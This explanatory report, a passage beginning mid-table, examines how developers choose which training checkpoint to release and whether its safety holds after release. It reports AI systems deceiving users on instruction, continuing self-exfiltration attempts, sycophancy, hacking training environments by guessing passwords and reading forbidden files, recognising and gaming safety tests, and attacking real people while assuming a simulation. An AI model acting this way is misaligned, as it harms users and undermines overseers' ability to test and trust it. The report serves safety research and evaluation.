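| All 20 checkpoints with Bonferroni | 197 | 4 | 44% for each |
| Fixed sequence | 99 | 8 | 93% for the first in the sequence |

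The results of fixed-sequence testing depend heavily on the order of the checkpoints. If a poor checkpoint comes first, the procedure will probably stop at once and certify nothing, even if the other 19 are excellent. This could happen in an oscillating run if the company tested its checkpoints in the order of training. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points along the list and divide the error among them, which would suit a run whose compliant checkpoints come in clusters.

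Using separate selection and test sets can take about as many answers as a Bonferroni correction. Choosing among 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts and then testing one on 99 new prompts takes 4,099 answers, while testing all 20 on 197 prompts with Bonferroni takes 3,940. The single fresh test is less likely to reject a good model that occasionally gives a harmful answer, but Bonferroni lets the company choose among several certified checkpoints.

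*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that these guarantees hold however good or bad the original model is and whatever the distribution of the data. But they again control an average over new cases like the test cases.

### Filtering models or training them to pass

A count of harmful answers measures something the developer directly wants to reduce. Misalignment is harder to test for, because developers must infer hidden aims from indirect signs, such as deceptive answers or suspicious patterns inside the network. A misaligned model may pass such a test, particularly if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers disagree about whether using such a test to choose models only filters out bad ones or slowly trains models to pass it.

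Suppose that 20% of a developer's training runs would produce a sound model and the rest a misaligned one, and that 95% of sound models and 15% of misaligned ones pass the test. If the developer tests one model from each run and discards the run if it fails, 31% of runs pass. Of those, 61% are sound, about three times the 20% without testing.

Suppose the training objective also penalizes failing the test. If hiding misalignment is easier than removing it, the misaligned models may all learn to pass. Passing then gives no evidence that a model is sound, and the chance that a passing model is sound falls back to 20%. This is the main argument for keeping misalignment tests out of training and using them only to accept or reject finished models.

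Selecting a checkpoint also passes much less information from the test to the model than training on the test does. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20), about as much as four yes-or-no answers. Training on the test computes a new gradient from every batch of answers and uses it to adjust each weight toward a better score.

But a few bits can be enough to defeat a weak test. Suppose the developer tests all 20 checkpoints of a run and releases one that passes. If each checkpoint of a misaligned run has an independent 15% chance of passing, at least one passes 96% of the time. Almost every run then yields a passing checkpoint, and the chance that a passing checkpoint is sound drops from 61% to 21%. This happens even if training never rewarded the model for hiding anything, because each misaligned run gets 20 chances to pass.

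The developer can avoid this by committing to one checkpoint before the test, or by requiring most of a run's checkpoints to pass. The second approach would separate sound runs from misaligned ones almost perfectly if the test's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that hides its aims well at one checkpoint is likely to hide them well at the next.

Repeated attempts blur the distinction further. After a failure, a developer usually changes the data or the settings, tests again and keeps the changes that helped. Over many rounds, this favours changes that improve the test score, whether or not the model becomes sound. Each failure should also lower the developer's confidence in the next attempt, because the attempts share ideas, data and people. If several runs have failed, the 20% was probably too optimistic.

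*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, nevertheless describes a benefit of repeated attempts. Developers who can detect misalignment can study ways to prevent or remove it by iterating against the detector, or even training against it, and this is more useful the more robust the detector is. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether iterating differs from optimising, since optimising against a detector may leave misalignment that the detector can no longer find. Both push towards a better score, though they differ in how strongly and how precisely they do so.

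Developers might also train on such tests. The online essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning) tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on measurable signs of good behaviour. It concedes that this partly optimises for misbehaviour that the signs do not reveal. But training may also make more models sound. If it raised the share of sound models from 20% to 70%, the developer would do better than with the 61% from filtering, even if the test became worthless. The right choice depends on how much training improves the models and how much it weakens the test, and a developer may have no reliable way to measure either.

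The argument for training on a signal is strongest when the signal is close to the behaviour the developer wants, such as refusing to give instructions for a poison. It is weakest when the signal is only a symptom of a deeper problem, because training can remove the symptom without fixing the problem. Choosing checkpoints by their rate of harmful answers is therefore less risky than choosing them by a deception detector's results, if the developer corrects for selection bias.

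A developer can use some detectors in training or selection and reserve another for a single final decision. Even the reserved detector may become less reliable, because a model that learns to pass one test may also learn to pass similar ones. If the developer responds to a failure on the reserved detector by picking another checkpoint or changing the training, that detector has become part of the selection process, and the developer needs a new one for the next final decision.

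## How AI developers choose the version they release

Large AI developers publish a lot about how they test their models but much less about how they choose which version to release. The main public record is the system card, a document released with a new model that describes its training, test results and known faults. System cards from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refer to checkpoints (which the company calls snapshots) and to release candidates, the versions that Anthropic would release if they passed the final checks. According to these cards, when a checkpoint fails a test, Anthropic usually changes the training and tests a later version rather than looking for a better checkpoint from earlier in the run.

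### The early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists three kinds of version that it tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. Some were checkpoints that had broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only", meaning that Anthropic had left out the training that makes a model refuse, so that refusals would not hide dangerous skills. The rest were final release candidates. Anthropic generally ran every test on every version.

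Some checkpoints did better on tests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores from all the checkpoints, so a dangerous skill that appeared in only one still counted when the company decided how strictly to guard the model. If decision-makers go by the highest score, selection bias makes them more cautious. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints with a true harmful rate of 5%, the highest measured rate averages about 8%.

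Behaviour also changed a great deal between the early checkpoints and the released model:

| Problem in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 | In the released model |
|---|---|
| Obeyed developers' instructions to deceive users, such as selling sham medical products, in almost every case | Back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models |
| Carried on with harmful text that an attacker had written as the start of its answer | Slightly worse than earlier models |
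| Invented details from a published experiment about a deceptive AI | Largely gone |
| Continued an attempt to copy itself off Anthropic's servers, once told that it had begun one | Largely still present |

The first problem was the most serious. With the right instructions, early candidates would help plan terrorist attacks or try to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful instructions of this kind. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, because it did not think the omission was the only cause. The last problem in the table persisted because ordinary training did little to discourage it and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late.

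These changes don't resemble the cycles of a multiplier. The model improved because people found a fault and changed the training, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the fault came back. But the episode shows that the safety of one checkpoint can be a poor guide to the safety of another from the same project.

Outside testers may examine a different checkpoint from the one released. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early checkpoint. Apollo found that it deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributes most of this deception to the model's excessive obedience, which had not yet been fixed. Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios in its own automated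 audit that the final model behaved roughly like other released models.

That judgement may well be right. The audit covered 414 conversations with the final model, and the repair addressed the cause that Anthropic had identified. But the warning had come from Apollo's tests, so running them again would have given a direct comparison. Anthropic had also used a small number of prompts derived from its audit in reinforcement learning, so the audit was not entirely separate from training. Anthropic considers the effect small and added new audit instructions as a precaution.

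Claude Opus 4 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on at least one safety measure. On tens of thousands of clearly harmful requests, it gave a harmful answer 1.57% of the time, compared with 1.04% for the older model. The rate was 2.08% when Opus 4 answered directly and 1.06% when it reasoned at length first. If Anthropic had set a limit of 2%, whether the model met it would have depended on which mode was tested. Extra safeguards on biology questions lowered the overall rate to 1.24%, which is within the margin of error of the older model's.

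### A fault that Anthropic found during training and released anyway

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes a similar process. The company tests several checkpoints, then bases the risk level on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless stated otherwise, the published results come from the final checkpoint. The main exception is a set of biology exercises with human participants, who generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint that Anthropic calls representative.

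Unlike the faults in Claude Opus 4, one fault in this model was still there at the end of training even though Anthropic discovered it relatively early in the run. Some training tasks placed the model in front of a login screen without giving it a password. The model could finish these tasks and earn the reward by guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a test from tasks without this flaw, and the final model tried to guess passwords in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, it also interfered with the computer system in more serious ways.

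Anthropic checked all its computer-use tasks and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It had screened the tasks before training, but with weaker models that couldn't find some of the ways to cheat, and it had not rechecked old tasks after improving its screening. It removed the flawed tasks from future runs and added others that discourage cheating. Picking a different checkpoint would probably not have helped much with password guessing, and going back to an older model would not have helped, because every released Claude model in the comparison guessed passwords in every attempt.

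Rare behaviour is harder to track across checkpoints. In one of thousands of trials that a partner ran on the final checkpoint and a near-final one, the model exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found in its records that the previous model, Claude Fable 5, had used the same trick. If a behaviour occurs once in 5,000 trials, a test with 1,000 trials will miss it 82% of the time. A checkpoint that shows such behaviour may therefore be no worse than one that doesn't.

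A developer who tests only the chosen checkpoint can also miss some of the harm that users encounter, because the released product may use other models too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for the general public, passes many requests about hacking or biology to older models. In one test, an automated attacker hid malicious instructions in coding material, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Some attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, but none did in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. On Anthropic's automated audit, Fable 5.1 with these fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused.

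Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, found no meaningful difference in how the new card summarises training. Anthropic's procedure has probably not changed much since September.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

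In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had passed the company's own checks, then withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version came to be released.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single candidate. The April candidate included changes to how the model used feedback from users, its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Combined changes can also exceed a numerical limit that each one meets separately. If a model has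 a harmful rate of 1.5% and four changes each add half a percentage point, every change passes a 3% limit alone, but the combined model is at 3.5%.

OpenAI tested the combined candidate, and the results were mixed. The candidate generally did well on the automated tests, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

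OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was not fully independent of the model's training. One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge its trials. The trial therefore measured the same approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured whether the answers deserved that approval. Fresh prompts and a correction for selection bias would have had the same limitation.

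OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI could reverse the change so quickly because it still had the previous version and knew how that version behaved with real users.

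OpenAI then changed its rules for approving releases. Problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of the problem is indirect or comes from people's impressions. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

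The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the expert testers. He has a strong case, since only the testers noticed anything wrong. But their warning was vague, and OpenAI has not published how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they are uneasy about most updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any particular one. A sensible response to a vague warning is to find its cause before the release, and a few days of testing for flattery might have been enough to do that.

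In this episode, OpenAI chose between a new version and the one already in use. The episode did not involve a cycle in training or, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, a choice among checkpoints of one run. OpenAI still made the wrong choice, because the checks it based its decision on did not measure the property that made the new version worse.

### Selection rules in research reports

Reports on research models and open models sometimes state the rule used to choose a version. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes training a model on example answers for 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out examples began to get worse after the first pass, but further training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings, so OpenAI chose the version with the best reward-model score on held-out prompts. Similarly, Chang and colleagues later found that choosing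 by validation loss led to worse checkpoints than choosing by the quality of the answers.

In 2023, Meta compared versions of Llama 2 by their scores from its latest reward models, which was cheap, and then had people evaluate the main ones. The company reported that the third version wrote worse rhyming poetry than its predecessors after learning only from answers sampled from the second. Meta responded by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

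In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, split its benchmarks for the Tülu 3 models into two groups. It used one group to guide development and kept the other for the end, which limits selection bias in the final results. For the OLMo 2 base models, it trained several copies on the same kind of data in different orders and averaged their weights, so the published models were not checkpoints from any single run.

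All of these rules aim at the best overall quality, rather than at the most helpful version whose harmful rate is under a fixed limit. Tülu 3's overall average included safety tests along with mathematics, coding and other skills, so a gain in mathematics could make up for a loss in safety, a trade that a constraint is supposed to prevent.

### When developers have to test, and who gets the final version

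Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to test its leading models for catastrophic risks before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more of the development process. Developers who sign agree to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and to run lighter tests at set points before then. They can define these points by the amount of computing used or the stage of development.

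Tests at set points in training can reveal a dangerous skill early. They are less useful for a property that rises and falls, because a test scheduled by the amount of computing used may land anywhere in the cycle. In the invented run with five checkpoints, a test at step 1,500 would have measured a harmful rate of 2.1%, but a developer who relied on that result to release step 1,800 would have released a model with a rate of 3.6%. The test before release therefore has to be run on the exact weights that users will get.

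The code also asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Anthropic says its framework for complying with such rules lets outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model", with or without safety training. In practice, outside evaluators have received different versions. Apollo had an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, and the partner that found the file-reading incident had final and near-final checkpoints of Fable 5.1. The American and British government institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic does not specify in its account which checkpoint they used.

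According to OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model, outside testers and the company's own tests for catastrophic risks used a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety tests used the released version. OpenAI judged that the changes between the two were small improvements, such as better formatting, and that the earlier results still applied. That argument is reasonable when the last stage of training is short and well understood, but it would be much weaker for a run whose safety cost was still oscillating.

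Evaluators also have limited time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess whether it could automate AI research. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR called its assessment preliminary and did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies. If evaluators have to wait for the final weights, the developer must either delay the release or give them less time, which helps explain why many evaluators test earlier versions.

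### What developers leave out

Anthropic mentions "multiple" checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 without saying how many, and its system card mostly reports scores for the released model. Readers can learn that early versions were worse, but without scores from throughout training they can't tell whether the rate of harmful behavior fell steadily or swung up and down, or how close the released checkpoint was to a worse one.

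The threshold for release is often unclear too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological risk and then makes a judgement, without explaining what result would have changed its decision. He thinks the judgements are right most of the time, but outsiders cannot check whether a model met an unstated threshold.

Some omissions are beyond a developer's control. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an older model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate but noted that it described only one of three related incidents separately. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe the other two, and that it considered them less worrying. The check was inventive, but it does not replace an independent review because Anthropic used its own model.

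Test results are also hard to interpret when a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. In the November 2026 forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema notes that Anthropic found signs of such recognition affecting a choice in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A newer version could score better partly because it recognises more tests.

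The most useful unpublished figure may be the number of candidates a developer put through the final safety tests. An unsafe model is far more likely to pass by luck when a developer tests 20 candidates than when it tests one, but the published score would look the same either way.

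## Whether the chosen checkpoint stays safe after release

The strongest reason not to worry about a checkpoint's history is that release freezes its weights. The harmful rate swings during training because the software keeps updating the model and λ, and those updates stop at release. If the company releases the checkpoint from step 1,500 and nobody changes the prompts, software or settings, its harmful rate will still be about 2.1% a year later, apart from the randomness in its answers.

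The path to those weights doesn't matter either. Two models with identical weights behave identically, even if one comes from a steady run and the other from a run that swung above and below the limit. In the second run, some checkpoints comply while others before and after them don't, but the compliance of those that do is as real as in a steady run.

This argument holds only under the conditions of the test. Users may send different prompts, and the developer or its customers may compress the model or train it further. The model may also have behaved unusually during the test because it recognised that it was being tested. An intermittent property is a warning sign because it suggests a thin margin between a checkpoint's true cost and the limit. At step 1,500 the company's model has a margin of only 0.9 percentage points.

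### When users' prompts differ from the test

Suppose that 5% of the test prompts are risky, that the model answers 10% of these harmfully, and that its overall harmful rate is 2.5%. Its rate on the other prompts must then be about 2.1%. If risky prompts grow to 15% of what users send, the overall rate becomes:

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 2.1% ≈ 3.3%

The model now violates the 3% limit, although its weights and its behavior on each kind of prompt haven't changed. It crosses the limit once risky prompts make up about 11% of the total. A checkpoint with an overall rate of 2.1% and the same 10% rate on risky prompts would have enough margin to stay under the limit, reaching 2.9% after the same change.

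The overall rate doesn't show how sensitive a model is to such a change. These three models would all score 2.5% on the original test:

| Harmful rate on risky prompts | Harmful rate on other prompts | Overall, 5% risky | Overall, 15% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

A test with 200 prompts would include only about ten risky ones, too few to tell the first two models apart. The company could instead test 400 risky prompts separately, which would measure a 10% rate to within about 1.5 points. It could then calculate the overall rate for any mix of prompts it expects.

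Developers can also make the test prompts more realistic. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes OpenAI's "deployment simulation", which tests unreleased models on a sample of conversations that people had with earlier models. This keeps the mix of prompts close to actual use at the time of the test, but it can't include requests that people will make only because the new model can do more.

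Software between the user and the model can change the input too. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested encoders that condense a prompt before a model processes it. With one encoder, a Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 62.8% to 10.9%. With another encoder and a later version of the model, it fell from 20.5% to 9.0%. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero, so a developer who checked only ordinary requests would have missed the drop. Developers are unlikely to keep a safety margin large enough to offset the larger of these drops, so the safety test has to cover the whole product, including any such encoder.

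### How close the weights are to a violation

A direct test of whether properties that come and go during training are fragile would make the same changes to two checkpoints with equal harmful rates, one from a steady run and one from an oscillating run. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on simulated robots in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, but they measured reward instead of a safety cost and did not group the policies by how steady their runs had been.

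One study took 600 policies from three training algorithms. For each policy, it computed 1,000 alternative next updates, each from different data, and measured the reward after each one. Policies with similar average rewards differed widely in how much the reward varied from one update to another. For some policies, up to roughly one update in ten cut the reward to less than half of its most common value.

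A robot that failed usually moved just like a successful one until a single misstep, after which it fell or got stuck. In one pair of policies with similar rewards, the fragile policy had learned a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other had learned an upright, very stable gait. Similarly, two checkpoints with a harmful rate of 2.1% could differ in how many small changes to their weights would push them over 3%.

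A developer can measure this fragility. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) made 64 randomly altered copies of each policy and recorded how large the alterations had to be before half the copies could no longer do the task. Policies trained with one evolutionary method tolerated alterations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO, depending on the definition of failure. The company could run the same test on its chosen checkpoint, counting a copy as failed when its harmful rate exceeds 3%.

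Small random changes to a language model's weights often leave it about as safe as before. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Peng and colleagues who described safety compensation) changed the weights of four open models in random directions and measured how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests. Each model stayed about as safe as the original within a certain distance, then abruptly became unsafe. The paper calls the safe region a "safety basin".

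To compare basins, they averaged a model's safety over many copies with altered weights, on a scale where 100 means that every copy refused every request. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73, although the unaltered models refused all but 0.2% and 2.5% of requests. The basin also depended on the system prompt. One Mistral model's score fell from 74 to 21 when they removed its default system prompt, so a change in the input can greatly reduce how much the weights can change before the model becomes unsafe.

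However, a wide basin did not protect against deliberate harmful fine-tuning. After training on a few harmful examples, both LLaMA2 and Vicuna answered more than 85% of harmful requests. LLaMA2 remained slightly safer. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that their score predicts the risk from fine-tuning, but two models are too few to establish that. Mixing safe examples into the harmful data kept both models safe.

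Random changes did so little damage partly because they are spread across so many directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change typically moves the model only about 1/84,000 of the change's length along any given direction. Fine-tuning follows the slope of a training objective, so it can move the model much further in a direction that affects safety. A test with random changes could therefore miss the direction in which the company's run crossed the limit.

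The company can check that direction without further training by mixing the weights of a compliant checkpoint with those of a violating one and testing the mixtures. If the harmful rate changed evenly between step 1,500 (2.1%) and step 1,800 (3.6%), it would reach 3% when the mixture was 60% of the way to the later checkpoint. If it reached 3% only 10% of the way there, the company would have a much stronger reason to choose another checkpoint. When Rahn and colleagues mixed policies this way, the reward rarely collapsed between two policies from the same run but often did between policies from different runs. Merging a safe checkpoint with an unrelated safe model may therefore be riskier than averaging neighbouring checkpoints from the same run, even if both originals pass the safety test.

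### Compressed copies

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which round each weight to one of 16 values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared such copies with the originals of three small models and found two changes in opposite directions. When the test supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. When the models chose their own first words, the copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

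Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have had these effects, and found that the error's direction also mattered. Random errors as large as the rounding error sometimes changed a model's results by several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and applying half of the error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 for the full error.

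An oscillating run gives limited evidence about how compression will affect safety. It shows that moving the weights in one direction leads to a violation, but rounding may move the model in a different direction, possibly making it more cautious. A wider margin still helps, because a developer can't know which way rounding will move the model before testing the compressed copy.

Tests of general ability are a poor substitute for testing the safety of the quantized model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests, and two became substantially less safe when quantized to 4 bits. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, had held up better than any other model on questions of medical knowledge.

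A developer can also save memory without changing the weights, by compressing the stored calculations that spare the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that compressing these to 4 bits turned between 0.4% and 20.2% of a model's refusals into compliant answers, depending on the model. The overall refusal rate often hid these changes. DeepSeek-7B refused 51.9% of 320 harmful requests before compression and 49.7% afterwards, a difference of seven requests. But it had lost 13.3% of its original refusals, or about 22, and gained about 15 new ones.

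Some of that turnover is probably noise. In Kaya's study, even 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. A few changed verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a copy is less safe. They matter more if the requests the copy no longer refuses are the most dangerous ones, which can't be determined from the overall rate.

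### Fine-tuning by customers

Customers often fine-tune a released model, and this can make it less safe even if the data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that initially refused almost every harmful request. After training on 100 ordinary examples, the models gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of the requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

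These models had started with harmful rates near zero, so a low measured rate does not guarantee that it would take a large change in the weights to make a model unsafe. The company might prefer step 1,500 to step 2,100 because 2.1% leaves more room than 2.8%, but the difference may mean little to a customer who fine-tunes the model. The result also suggests that stable properties can be fragile, since every model in the study was reliably safe before fine-tuning.

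Guo and colleagues found that refusals lost in fine-tuning were easy to restore. They traced the signals for refusing and complying through one model's layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal remained, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting each answer with a fixed phrase that typically opens a refusal cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without further training.

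Damage on this scale may not be typical of the fine-tuned models that people publish. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public models related to two small open models. In the Llama group, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the original's, but one of the eight models scored 6.2 points above it. The eight included an earlier base model that had never had instruction training, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. In the Qwen group, safety did not fall on average. Both groups were small, and the selection was meant to include some models that people had made unsafe on purpose, so the averages are only a rough guide to what an ordinary customer would see.

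Han and Takahashi also built a patch that strengthens refusals in any model fine-tuned from the same original. It raised the Llama group's safety by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss. In the Qwen group, gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability and in the handling of harmless requests. A developer who offers such a patch would need to test each patched model for excessive refusals as well as for harm.

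### Tests that the model recognises

Frozen weights guarantee the same behaviour only in the same situation, and a model may respond differently to a test than to a real request. Chow (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post article *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

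A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But if it suspects a test nearly every time, the company has few answers given without suspicion to compare with the rest. Suppose the company collects 500 answers and the model suspects a test in all but 20. Even if all 20 are harmless, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harmful rate is below about 14% when the model doesn't suspect a test. Those 20 answers may also come from unusual prompts, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

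A model that suspects it is being tested can look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could finish by cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative, covering a single task over a couple of days, but it suggests that a newer model's test score can depend much more on small cues than an older model's did.

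Tests can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A false description had the opposite effect to a true one. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as testing.

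A model that believes a situation is simulated may also take less care. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

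A developer needs a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. A constraint does not necessarily encourage this. If the prompts that measure the cost are easy to recognise, a model could lower the measured rate by being careful only on those prompts, and λ would then fall even if the model were no safer on others. OpenAI's o3 recognised more tests as its training went on, so a later checkpoint's good score may depend more on recognising the test than the same score from an earlier checkpoint. Sampling real conversations for the test makes it harder to recognise, and checking behaviour after release can show whether the test score was accurate. Such checks may be getting harder, though, because several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems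 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Use before release and training after it

A safe final checkpoint protects only the people who use that checkpoint. Companies often use models internally long before release, including versions that may later fail a safety test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught several recent incidents, because the incidents arose earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing still holds. If the rate of harmful behavior swings during a training run, a company needs to test each checkpoint before its staff or automated systems rely on it.

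Frozen weights protect a checkpoint only until it is trained further. Its behavior then depends on whether the training objective still includes the limit. A customer's fine-tuning normally has no multiplier, which in the undamped example is the same as holding λ at zero, so the cost keeps rising by 0.1 at every step.

A developer who resumes constrained training restarts the loop, and the result depends on the starting value of λ. For example, the checkpoint from step 32 of the undamped run has a cost 0.59 below the limit and a λ of 0.97. If the software restores both the model and λ, the run continues as before, and the cost crosses the limit 16 steps later and peaks about 0.7 above it. If the software restores only the model and starts λ at zero, the cost crosses the limit after 6 steps and peaks about 1.1 above it. The released checkpoint was the safest in its part of the cycle, but this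 only briefly delays the updated model from crossing the limit.

Limiting how far later training can move a model's weights can preserve its safety in very small problems. *SafeAdapt* (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid safely, then trained it on a second task. Ordinary training on the second task reduced its safety on the first from 100% to zero. A common method that discourages changes to important weights left it at 30% on average across ten runs. The paper's own method kept it at 100% by calculating a set of weights within which the agent always ranks some safe action above every unsafe one, then keeping the update inside that set. The grid had only 16 squares, and this calculation would be far harder for a language model because nobody can list its unsafe answers in advance.

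For language models, a developer can at least choose training data that weakens safety less. Bach and colleagues ranked harmless training examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the model's weights. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a random selection raised the success rate of attacks to 12.7%. The same number of examples raised it to 18.4% when they had the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% when they came from near the middle of the ranking. The safety basin also shrank in every case, from a score of 78.5 to 57.0 with the random selection, 48.8 with the largest gradients and 65.5 with those near the middle. The next update would therefore start with less room for error, even if the model still passed its safety test.

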